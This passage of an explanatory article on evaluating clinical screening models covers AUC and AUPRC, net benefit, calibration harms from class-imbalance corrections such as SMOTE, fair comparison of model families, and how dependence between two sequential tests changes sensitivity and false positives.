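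The preference for AUPRC seems to have spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was preferable. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew scores from two normal curves, as in the example here, and varied the share of cases from 1% to 50%. The AUC stayed constant, while the AUPRC changed drastically. They tried subtracting or dividing out the effect of prevalence, but no simple correction worked. They accept that precision–recall curves are highly informative for comparing models on the same dataset.

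Their work also shows that the AUC can be more misleading than the AUPRC. When they added only very low-scoring negatives to a dataset, the AUC rose and the AUPRC did not change. A screening study could therefore raise its AUC by recruiting more volunteers who are obviously healthy, even though the test is no better at separating cases from borderline patients.

Both sides accept that a test can have a high AUC and a low PPV, so they mostly disagree about which summary to prefer. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports the AUC for ranking and average precision for the patients with the highest scores. For a screening programme, the PPV at its own threshold and prevalence is more directly useful than AUPRC, which averages PPV over many thresholds that the programme would never use.

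Partial AUC measures the area under only part of the ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when only the highest scores matter, and limit the false-positive rate to 10%. They compared two models that predict which parts of an antibody bind to their target. The full AUCs were 0.89 and 0.87, but the better model's partial AUC was 0.07 higher. For screening 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, even a 10% limit is loose, since it allows 990 false positives for at most 100 true ones.

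Van Calster and colleagues see no sound basis for such limits, because the lowest acceptable specificity depends on both prevalence and sensitivity. They illustrated the partial AUC for ADNEX by ignoring sensitivities below 80%. It was 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, so specificity averaged about 70% over the remaining range.

### Net benefit

Net benefit takes account of the harm done by each kind of error:

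net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the threshold, stated as a predicted risk. At a threshold of 10%, where a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false positive, the formula subtracts one-ninth of a case from the cases found for each false positive.

At that threshold, the net benefit of ADNEX was 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.44. For comparison, the net benefit is 0 if no one is given advanced surgery and 0.43 if everyone is.

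The small difference between 0.44 and 0.43 is easier to understand in terms of operations. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours an unnecessary operation but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as 9 false positives, those 20 cancers offset 180 of the avoided operations. The net gain is equivalent to 116 fewer unnecessary operations with no extra cancers missed.

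A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Readers who disagree about the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms can each find the result at the threshold that fits their view. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians had considered defensible.

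Unlike the AUC, net benefit also reflects calibration, so a badly calibrated model can have a lower net benefit than treating everyone or no one, even if it ranks people well. But net benefit is hard to compare across populations because its maximum is the prevalence. The same value can also correspond to very different numbers of missed cases and false positives.

### Error rates per cell and per patient

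A correct error rate can still mislead if it is measured on the wrong unit, such as drawings instead of patients. RoCA's neural network scored 95% of drawings correctly, but the test classified only 76% of patients correctly. The malaria study shows how large this gap can become.

Al Kafi and colleagues used 27,558 images of single red blood cells, half of them infected, from 150 patients with malaria and 50 without. Sensitivity was 93.4% and specificity 95.9%. Because the two classes were the same size, the accuracy of 94.6% was the average of sensitivity and specificity and did not hide a weakness in either. But a clinic needs a result for each patient, so the researchers calculated what would happen if a patient counted as infected once a minimum number of their cells tested positive.

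| Positive cells required | Infected patients flagged (of 150) | Uninfected patients flagged (of 50) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 43 | 100% | 14% |
| 2 | 149 | 31 | 99.3% | 38% |
| 3 | 148 | 18 | 98.7% | 64% |
| 5 | 144 | 7 | 96.0% | 86% |
| 10 | 131 | 0 | 87.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 95 | 0 | 63.3% | 100% |

When one positive cell was enough to flag a patient, the model flagged 43 of the 50 uninfected patients. Each healthy cell had a 4.1% chance of a false positive, and uninfected patients had an average of 68.3 cells each. If errors were independent, about 6% of uninfected patients (0.959^68.3) would have no false positives, and about 94% would have at least one. The observed figure was lower, at 86%, probably because patients had different numbers of cells and false positives tended to cluster in the same patients.

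Accuracy per patient would still be 78.5% under this rule, because three-quarters of the patients had malaria. Specificity per cell would have to be about 99.9% to give a specificity of 95% per patient, assuming independent errors and 68 cells per patient.

Requiring more positive cells reduces false alarms, but it misses more infected patients, particularly those with few infected cells. With a minimum of three, sensitivity was 94.7% in the quarter of patients with the lowest share of infected cells and 100% in the rest. How well a fixed minimum works also depends on how many cells the model examines. At the same error rate, 1,000 healthy cells would produce about 41 false positives, far above any minimum in the table.

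### The minimum to report

In their 2025 review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures. They consider four essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks in people with and without the condition. They consider sensitivity and specificity optional. They advise against F1, the only measure that failed both of their criteria.

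When a screening test leads to a second test, readers need the first test's sensitivity and specificity, both calculated per patient. Sensitivity limits how many cases the second test can confirm, and specificity determines how many healthy people have to take it. Readers also need the threshold and how the researchers chose it, because sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. They need the prevalence in the study and in the intended population to judge whether a reported positive predictive value or accuracy will carry over.

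Each rate needs a confidence interval, which shows how much it could differ from the true value by chance. RoCA's specificity of 65.5% comes from 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 80%. So anywhere from a fifth to just over half of all unimpaired people might need the second test. In the malaria study, requiring at least ten positive cells gave a specificity of 100%, with an interval of 93% to 100%.

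A large study of a rare condition can still contain too little information about the people who might need referral. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) used simulations and US records of births and infant deaths to examine when a model has enough data to support referral decisions. Under a rule that considered the whole population, the data counted as sufficient while more than half of the risk profiles that might need referral were still too uncertain to classify. This happened because people who were clearly at low risk far outnumbered the uncertain cases. A stricter rule that considered only the profiles that might need referral was still not met after 300,000 births.

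## What the choice of model changes, and what it does not

A different type of model may rank people better, which raises the ROC curve, so it finds more cases at the same specificity. Or it may rank them no better, but its default cut-off, such as 0.5, may fall at a different point on the same curve. Changing the old model's cut-off would have the same effect. Published comparisons often mix the two effects because they report each model's sensitivity and specificity at its default cut-off.

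### Two models with the same ranking

In the two-curve example, 1% of people have the condition and the AUC is 0.92. Suppose one team trains a model on data with the same prevalence, and another team trains one on data in which half the people are cases. The two models rank everyone identically, and both teams call a result positive when the predicted risk is at least 0.5.

At a score of x, the first model's predicted odds are (1/99) × e^(2x − 2), as before. The second model's predicted odds are e^(2x − 2), because cases and healthy people were equally common in its training data.

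| Training data | Score at which predicted risk reaches 0.5 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cases | 3.3 | 10% | 99.95% |
| 50% cases | 1 | 84% | 84% |

Lowering the first model's threshold from 50% to 1% would give exactly the second model's results, though a paper comparing the two might describe the first as specific and the second as sensitive.

Models with the same AUC can still have different ROC curves. Suppose a third model's scores have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2 in people with the condition, and the same distribution as before in healthy people. Its AUC is also 0.92. At 99% specificity, it finds 66% of cases, compared with 37% for the first two models. At 60% specificity, it does slightly worse, finding 93% compared with 96%. This pattern can occur when a test picks out some cases very clearly and others hardly at all. The third model is much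 better for a screening programme that needs high specificity, despite having the same AUC.

Reviews that list tests side by side can mislead in the same way. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) lists blood tests with specificities from 70% to 100%. One lung cancer test, ARTEMIS-DELFI, appears twice, detecting 47% of stage I cancers at 80% specificity and 62% at 70%. Another, MFS-CNN, detects only 43%, but at 98% specificity. Among 10,000 healthy people, MFS-CNN would produce about 200 false positives, while ARTEMIS-DELFI would produce 2,000 at 80% specificity or 3,000 at 70%.

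### How each family produces its score

Logistic regression multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

*Simpler predictive models provide higher accuracy for ovarian cancer detection* (Wood, Roy and Ballew, 2025) gives a model with a single predictor, the blood protein CA125. The cut-off concentration of 52.2 units per millilitre is 2.78 on the model's standardised scale. Multiplying this by the coefficient, 1.39, and adding the constant, −1.84, gives 2.02, which corresponds to a score of 0.88. This score can't be read as an 88% risk of cancer, because the researchers gave cases and healthy people equal total weight in training. They estimate that only 15.5% of American women above the cut-off would have ovarian cancer.

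Logistic regression makes systematic errors when risk does not rise or fall steadily with a predictor, or when two predictors matter only in combination, unless the modeller adds terms for these patterns. Decision trees can fit them without added terms, because each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors.

A random forest averages the answers of hundreds of trees, each built from a random sample of the patients. The average reaches 0 or 1 only if all the trees agree, so the scores tend to be too moderate. If the condition is rare, even fairly clear cases may score below 0.5. Boosting methods, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, build trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Their scores tend to be too extreme.

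*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets. The average gap between predicted and observed risk (expected calibration error) was 0.023 for random forests and 0.082 for boosted trees. Adding trees improved the forests' calibration but worsened the boosted models' calibration. These tendencies have many exceptions. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families on ten clinical datasets. Its boosted-tree model (XGBoost) for undiagnosed diabetes was well calibrated, whereas a random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care gave risks that were far too extreme.

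A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. Its score is the distance from that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, so it needs a further step to become a probability. When cases are rare and overlap with healthy people, the boundary tends to sit too close to the cases, and the default cut-off of zero misses many of them.

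A deep network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums. The last layer often uses the same formula as logistic regression, but applies it to features that the earlier layers compute from the raw data. Deep networks are often overconfident, so a score of 0.99 may correspond to a much lower observed risk.

The same cut-off therefore means different things in different model families. *In silico tool for identification of colorectal cancer from cell-free DNA biomarkers* (2025) reports a cut-off of 0.60 for a boosted model, 0.73 for logistic regression and 1.00 for naive Bayes. All three had the same sensitivity and specificity in the validation group. The percentages imply that each model found 18 of 26 cancers and cleared 27 of 29 people without cancer.

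### Class weights, resampling and synthetic cases

When a condition is rare, a model can make few errors in training by classifying almost everyone as negative. Developers often respond by giving more weight to the training examples of people who have the condition.

Class weights do this by multiplying the training penalty for errors on cases by a factor w. Suppose that people with a certain set of predictor values have a true risk of p, and the model gives them a predicted risk of q. With the usual penalty for models that predict probabilities, the expected penalty is

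−w × p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

It is smallest when

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

The predicted odds are then w times the true odds. At 1% prevalence, "balanced" weights set w to 99, so a true risk of 1% becomes a predicted risk of 50%. Using a cut-off of 0.5 therefore treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false positive, the same ratio that the Youden index implies at this prevalence.

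*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a model with a weight of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else. With these weights, someone with a true risk of 1% would get a predicted risk of about 56%.

Resampling changes the training data instead. Undersampling discards healthy people's records at random until the groups are the same size, which loses information, while oversampling duplicates the records of people with the disease. Both multiply the odds of disease in the training data by the same factor w, so in theory they shift the predicted risks as class weights do.

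SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates artificial cases. It takes a real case, picks one of its five nearest neighbours among the other cases, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

new case = case + λ × (neighbour − case), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If two patients have marker levels of 40 and 60 and λ is 0.25, the artificial patient has a level of 45. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited SMOTE by November 2026.

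In 2022, research on class imbalance rarely considered calibration. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested how corrections for class imbalance affect logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They trained models on data from 2,695 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, where 518 of the tumours were malignant, and tested them on data from another 674 women. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling.

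At a cut-off of 0.5, the models trained on the original data had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Resampling the training data raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity to between 74% and 78%. Lowering the original models' cut-off to 0.192, the share of tumours in the training data that were malignant, gave sensitivity and specificity in the same ranges.

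The resampled models also overestimated risk. Their calibration intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, so the predicted odds were about 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. This fits the formula, since there were 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one. When referral required a predicted risk of 30% or more, using these models was worse than referring no one.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression and called for studies of other families. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues then ran simulations with several machine-learning methods in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025), and again found overestimated risks.

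Andersen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from 605,842 patients. On average, oversampling changed the AUC by −0.002, undersampling by −0.004 and SMOTE by −0.01. In the diabetes data, where 4% of people had the condition, oversampling left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but made the predicted odds about 26 times too high, close to the factor of 24 that the formula gives.

Resampling can also make the ranking worse. The AUC of Andersen and colleagues' model for cardiovascular death fell from 0.73 to 0.62 with SMOTE, perhaps because the data contained few deaths to interpolate from.

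Some developers have stopped resampling for these reasons. *IHIT-BED*, a deep-learning model that screens emergency patients for bacteria in the blood, was trained on data in which 6.6% of results were positive. Its developers did not correct the imbalance, citing the risk of miscalibration.

### Where resampling does improve the ranking

There is also evidence in favour of resampling. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kovács of 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. Changing the threshold could not have produced these gains, because it does not change the curve. But the benchmark did not include a strong tree ensemble, and the gains mostly disappear in studies that do.

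In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE beat training on the original data in 83.5% of comparisons by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which depends on the chosen threshold. By AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds, SMOTE won in only 49.7%. With random forests and boosted trees, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a better geometric mean than SMOTE.

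Liu's results are more favourable to SMOTE. The average AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.867, and the calibration error rose only from 0.052 to 0.061. But in four of the five datasets, cases made up at least 24% of the data, so the formula would predict only a modest shift in risk. In the fifth, cases made up 1.4%, and SMOTE raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.019, which is larger than the prevalence of 0.014.

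Class weights had even less effect on calibration in Liu's data, raising the error only to 0.058. The formula assumes a model that outputs smoothly varying probabilities, but a fully grown tree keeps dividing patients until each final group contains only cases or only healthy people. Weighting cannot change a share of 0% or 100%, which is probably part of the reason the effect was so small.

Other apparent gains come from mistakes. If researchers apply SMOTE before they set the test patients aside, some artificial training cases will be near-copies of test patients. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications contain this mistake. They cite a re-examination of more than 20 studies predicting preterm birth, in which the studies' near-perfect results collapsed when the data were split first.

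### Loss functions and recalibration

Deep-learning researchers usually change the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. Some versions give more weight to rare classes, some give less weight to examples the network already classifies easily, and others adjust the scores for how common each class is. Intharah and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who trained a network's early layers on the natural data and rebalanced only the final classifier, which worked better than rebalancing from the start. This suggests that rebalancing deep networks also mainly moves the decision boundary and does little to improve the features they learn.

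Recalibration after training converts the scores into more accurate risks. For a model trained with class weights or random resampling, the simplest method is to divide the predicted odds by w. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* found very poor calibration in resampled logistic and tree-based models and proposes a correction of this kind. Liu found that this correction does not work for SMOTE, which changes the characteristics of the cases as well as their number.

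Two other methods learn the conversion from a separate set of patients. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. In Liu's data, the calibration error after SMOTE fell from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression. The AUC also fell, to about 0.85, erasing the gain from SMOTE, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training data. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration.

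Neither method reverses the order of any two people, so recalibrating a finished model leaves the ROC curve essentially unchanged. But it can move the operating point substantially if the probability cut-off stays the same. In the two-curve example, after recalibrating the model trained on balanced data, a cut-off of 0.5 would correspond to a score of 3.3 instead of 1. A clinic that installed the update without changing the cut-off would miss 90 of the 100 cases instead of 16.

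### Comparisons at fixed specificity

Comparing models at the same specificity removes differences that come only from their cut-offs. The remaining differences may still have little to do with the type of model. For example, DELFI-Pro, a blood test for ovarian cancer, combines two proteins, CA125 and HE4, with patterns in the DNA fragments that circulate in blood. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI 'Liquid Biopsies' Using Cell-Free DNA, Protein Biomarkers, Could Aid Early Detection* (2024), the combination improved detection even in early-stage disease.

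Wood and colleagues reanalysed the public data and found that the laboratory had processed 42 of the 94 cancer samples in the training set in early batches that contained no healthy samples. Several measures of chromosome copy number differed between these batches and the later ones, so the model could use batch differences as signs of cancer. Wood and colleagues removed the 42 samples and retrained the model.

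| Model | Sensitivity at >99% specificity (cross-validation) | AUC in the validation group |
|---|---|---|
| DELFI-Pro as published | 80% | 0.93 |
| DELFI-Pro without the 42 samples | 67% | 0.95 |
| CA125 and HE4, Wood and colleagues' model | 70% | 0.99 |
| CA125 and HE4, DELFI-Pro team's model | 72% | 0.98 |

CA125 alone had a sensitivity of 69%. All of these models are logistic regressions, so the differences come from their inputs and training data. The simpler models used one or two measurements instead of dozens.

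Differences of a few percentage points are too small to rank the models. With 94 cancers, the gap between 69% and 72% is about three women, and the retrained DELFI-Pro had only 52 cancers left in cross-validation. In the reanalysis, the DNA measurements, which require sequencing, had no demonstrated benefit over a cheap protein test.

The choice of threshold can also greatly affect how well a competing test performs. The DELFI-Pro team set each threshold above the highest score in a healthy person, which gave 128.5 units per millilitre for CA125. Wood and colleagues allowed one false positive among the 182 healthy women, and the threshold fell to 52.2. One woman's unusually high result had more than doubled the CA125 threshold, and a higher threshold finds fewer cancers.

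The algorithms do differ in a second comparison. *Minimizing and quantifying uncertainty in AI-informed decisions* (Curtis, Panda and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIGHT, a type of random forest with about 100,000 trees. Each tree uses one group of patients to choose its questions, a second to estimate risks and the rest to measure performance.

Curtis and colleagues tested MIGHT on blood samples from 102 patients with advanced cancers and 250 people without known cancer. At 98% specificity, which meant 5 false positives, it found 73 of the 102 cancers, a sensitivity of 72%. The trade magazine CLP reports this result for 352 patients and 648 controls, but those totals probably include people from other parts of the study.

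The best competing algorithm on the same data, TabPFN, had a sensitivity of 71%. TabPFN is a neural network for tables of data, and its developers trained it in advance on millions of artificial datasets. MIGHT's main advantage was consistency. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times on data from the same people, and MIGHT's sensitivity typically varied by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 3 for TabPFN.

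This consistency helps researchers rank sets of measurements, but it doesn't show how the result would vary with different patients. With 102 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is still about 62% to 79%.

The choice of measurements mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 44 sets of DNA measurements, MIGHT's sensitivity ranged from 9% to 72%, and adding a second set to the best one never increased sensitivity in this group. The 72% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of 44 results and all the cancers were advanced.

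A better algorithm also cannot separate diseases that produce the same signal. CLP reports that some of the DNA fragment patterns also appear in people with lupus or blood clots. Training MIGHT on data about inflammation reduced these false positives but did not eliminate them.

### Logistic regression against machine learning

Christodoulou and colleagues concluded in a 2019 systematic review that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression for clinical prediction. Most clinical prediction models use a table of measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

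Recent results on tabular data are only slightly more favourable to machine learning. In Andersen and colleagues' data, logistic regression and CatBoost both had an AUC of 0.84 for diabetes in 768 women. For raised ketones in people with type 1 diabetes, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.78 and logistic regression 0.76. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, this difference in AUC would raise sensitivity at 90% specificity from about 39% to 42%. According to Intharah and colleagues, TabPFN's developers report that it outperforms all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The clinical comparisons here do not support so strong a claim, but the 2019 conclusion is too old to settle the question for such models.

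In images and raw signals, the useful information lies in how neighbouring values relate to each other. Logistic regression applied directly to a mammogram would need a separate coefficient for every pixel, so a tumour a centimetre further left would fall under different coefficients. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes this as building an assumption about images into the model's structure.

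When the input is an image, a deep network can raise the whole ROC curve, because it extracts information that a simpler model never receives. In the historical NHS data, Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader, at a slightly lower specificity. This is strong evidence that the network extracts useful information from the image, although the comparison was with a radiologist, not simpler software. If a radiologist or another program has already turned the image into a few good measurements, logistic regression may be enough to combine them.

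### What a fair comparison requires

To compare two families of model, researchers should give both the same measurements from the same people and put equal effort into tuning them. Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a method for imbalanced data reported their own method as the best overall. In one of the papers, the researchers chose settings for their own method from 294 combinations, and settings for plain SMOTE from 2.

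The models also have to be compared at the same specificity. In the two-curve example, lowering specificity from 98% to 97% raises sensitivity from 48% to 55%, so a one-point mismatch could be mistaken for a better model. Researchers should set each model's threshold in advance, on separate data, to reach the target specificity. The two specificities will still differ slightly by chance in the test group. Researchers should report both specificities, along with the sensitivities read from the two ROC curves at exactly the target specificity.

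Finally, the difference in sensitivity needs its own confidence interval. If both models test the same n cases, and b of them are found only by the first model and c only by the second, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose the first model finds 72 of 100 cases and the second finds 66 of the same 100. Only the first model finds 10 of these cases, and only the second finds 4. The difference in sensitivity is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13. If the models had been tested on separate groups of 100 cases, the interval would run from about −7 to 19. With 400 shared cases and the same proportions, it would run from about 2 to 10, which would be reasonable evidence that the first model finds more cases.

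## What happens to the errors when two tests are used in sequence

A screening programme that uses two tests needs a rule for combining their results. Under the AND rule, the final result is positive only if both tests are positive. Under the OR rule, one positive result is enough. When the tests are done in sequence, the AND rule requires a second test only for people who test positive on the first, because a negative result already decides the outcome. The OR rule requires one only for people who test negative on the first.

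Suppose a programme starts with the test from the two-by-two table, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, then adds an equally accurate second test whose errors are independent of the first test's. The results for 10,000 people at 1% prevalence are as follows.

| | Cases found (of 100) | False positives | PPV | People who need the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | none |
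| AND rule | 81 | 99 | 45% | 1,080 |
| OR rule | 99 | 1,881 | 5.0% | 8,920 |

Compared with using one test alone, requiring both tests to be positive (the AND rule) removes 90% of the false positives but misses nine more cases. Accepting a positive result from either test (the OR rule) detects nine more cases than one test alone but nearly doubles the false positives.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a third rule, "believe the extreme", in which only people with an unclear first result take the second test. The first test then needs two thresholds. In the two-curve example, suppose that scores above 2 count as positive, scores below 0.5 count as negative, and everyone in between takes a second test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. About 2,870 people need the second test, and the programme finds 89 cases with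 about 510 false positives. Under the AND rule, everyone above 0.5 would take the second test, and the programme would find 84 cases with about 310 false positives. The third rule finds more cases because it counts every score above 2 as positive without a second test, but 225 of the people with those scores are healthy.

Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease use this design. *A two-step workflow based on plasma p-tau217* (Brum, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a confirmatory brain scan or spinal fluid analysis only for patients whose level of the protein p-tau217 is inconclusive. In *Plasma biomarker strategies to reduce diagnostic uncertainty*, 27.4% of patients with mild cognitive impairment fell into this uncertain range. The same protein can also be used in an AND rule. In *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease*, researchers tested people without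 cognitive symptoms and confirmed only the positive results.

Terminology varies between papers. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an infection in sheep, uses "serial testing" for the AND rule and "parallel testing" for the OR rule. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, use similar words only to describe timing, so their "series" tests can follow either rule.

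### Tests that err on the same people

The figures above are for two tests that err independently. Real tests often err on the same people, which is called conditional dependence. Its size can differ between people with the condition and people without it, so researchers have to measure it separately in each group.

Let cov(D) be the covariance of the two results among people with the condition. It is the share of them who test positive on both tests, minus the share expected under independence, Se1 × Se2. Let cov(N) be the same quantity among people without the condition, where the expected share is (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2). For the AND rule,

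sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + cov(D)

specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) + cov(N)]

For the OR rule,

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) − cov(D)

specificity = Sp1 × Sp2 + cov(N)

Both covariances are zero if the tests are independent. If the tests tend to agree, the covariances are positive, and the AND rule misses fewer cases but also removes fewer false positives. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two results' standard deviations gives a correlation, which is easier to interpret. The next table applies the AND rule to the two 90% tests, with the same correlation in both groups.

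| Correlation | Cases found (of 100) | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 83 | 322 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 545 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 88 | 767 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the number of false positives that remain, compared with no correlation. At a correlation of 1, the second test always repeats the first result and adds nothing.

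Tests tend to agree when they measure similar biology, or when both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, according to *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016). They can also disagree more often than chance would predict, for example if each detects a different subgroup of patients. The published version of *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives an example from COVID-19. A PCR test detects the virus, while an antibody test detects antibodies, which can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus may be gone.

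The AND rule cannot find more cases than either test finds alone, however dependent the tests are, because everyone who is positive on both tests is also positive on each. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the largest possible value of cov(D) as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus Se1 × Se2. Adding Se1 × Se2 gives the AND rule's maximum sensitivity, which equals the smaller of the two sensitivities. By the same reasoning, the AND rule's specificity is never below that of either test.

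### A stool test taken twice

Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate dependence with data from Oxford on the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects blood in stool. General practitioners use it to decide which patients with bowel symptoms need a colonoscopy. The data cover 1,309 patients who took the test twice, with the same threshold each time. Ten of them had colorectal cancer.

| First result | Second result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
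|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 66 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 48 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 | 1,122 |

The first test alone found 9 of the 10 cancers and gave 129 false positives among the 1,299 patients without cancer. Requiring two positive results would have reduced the cancers found to 8 and the false positives to 63. Specificity would have risen from 90% to 95%.

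That is a much smaller improvement than we would expect if the two tests' errors were independent. The first test gave a false positive in 9.9% of patients without cancer. At that rate, about 13 of the 129 would have tested positive again. At the second test's own rate of 8.5%, the number would have been 11. The correlation between the two tests among patients without cancer was 0.48.

Among patients without cancer, 49% of those with a false positive on the first test also tested positive on the second, compared with only 4% of those whose first result was negative. The second test's specificity was therefore about 91% overall but only 51% in the patients whose false positives it would have needed to correct. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this as the general pattern. When tests are dependent, the second test's accuracy differs between people who tested positive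 on the first and people who tested negative.

The PPV rose from 6.5% after one positive result to 11.3% after two. With the same 8 cancers but only 11 remaining false positives, the PPV would have been 42%.

This is probably because FIT detects blood from any source. A patient with bleeding haemorrhoids may well test positive both times. Repeating the test can correct errors that vary by chance from sample to sample, but not errors with a lasting cause. A second test reduces false positives only to the extent that the two tests wrongly flag different healthy people. Colonoscopy is a better second test than another FIT partly because a doctor looking at the bowel can usually tell haemorrhoids from a tumour.

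The results for patients with cancer are much less certain. The test with 80% sensitivity detected no cancers that the test with 90% sensitivity missed, so the AND rule's sensitivity was also 80%. But with only ten cancers, the 95% confidence interval for that 80% runs from about 49% to 94%.

*Single and double faecal immunochemical test strategies are effective in risk stratification* provides a second dataset, with more cancers. It covers 980 patients with rectal bleeding who took two FITs, 46 of whom had cancer. Among the 934 without cancer, 297 were positive on the first test and 169 on both, compared with about 80 expected on both if the two tests' errors were independent. Requiring both tests to be positive (the AND rule) would have removed 43% of the first test's false positives and reduced the number of cancers found from 45 to 42. Both datasets come from patients with symptoms, so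 the figures may differ in screening, where fewer people have visible bleeding.

The OR rule's results differ more between the two groups of patients. In Oxford, it would have added 48 false positives without finding another cancer. *Double faecal immunochemical testing in patients with symptoms suspicious of colorectal cancer* reports on all 2,637 patients in the cohort that included the bleeding patients. In that cohort, however, a second FIT halved the number of missed cancers, and the OR rule's sensitivity was 96.6%. The Oxford data contain too few cancers to contradict these results.

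The covariances are often unknown because nobody has given both tests to the same people, and manufacturers usually report each test's accuracy separately. Fanshawe and colleagues advise trying a range of plausible correlations. Starting from the first test's results, they calculated that two FITs under the OR rule would have a sensitivity of 99% if the tests were independent and 94.5% if their correlation were 0.5. They also ask researchers to publish tables like the one above so that others can calculate the dependence directly. Where several studies exist, *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) describes how to pool them and estimate the covariance separately in people with and without the disease.

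### Which kind of agreement helps

Under the AND rule, agreement between the tests helps among people with the condition and hurts among people without it. With the two 90% tests, suppose the correlation is 0.75 among cases and 0 among healthy people. The rule then finds 88 of 100 cases with 99 false positives, a PPV of 47%. If the correlations are swapped and each test's own accuracy stays the same, the rule finds 81 cases with 767 false positives, a PPV of 9.5%.

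Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved this for whole ROC curves in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. They studied software that examines images first and declares some of them negative, so that a radiologist never reads them. This rule-out design follows the AND rule, because both the software and the radiologist must call a case positive for the result to be positive. Keeping the software's threshold fixed while varying the radiologist's traces out a ROC curve for the pair. The curve covers only part of the usual range. If the software sends 55% of healthy people on to the radiologist, the pair's false-positive rate cannot exceed 55%.

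The theorem states that the area under this partial curve increases when the two sets of scores become more correlated among diseased people, and decreases when they become more correlated among healthy people. With the radiologist's threshold held fixed, a higher correlation among diseased people makes more of them positive on both tests, so sensitivity rises while the false-positive rate stays the same, and the curve moves up. A higher correlation among healthy people raises the false-positive rate while sensitivity stays the same, so the curve moves to the right.

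When the software rules out a patient, it changes the result only if the radiologist would have flagged that patient. In that case, the software adds a missed cancer if the patient has cancer and prevents a false positive if the patient is healthy.

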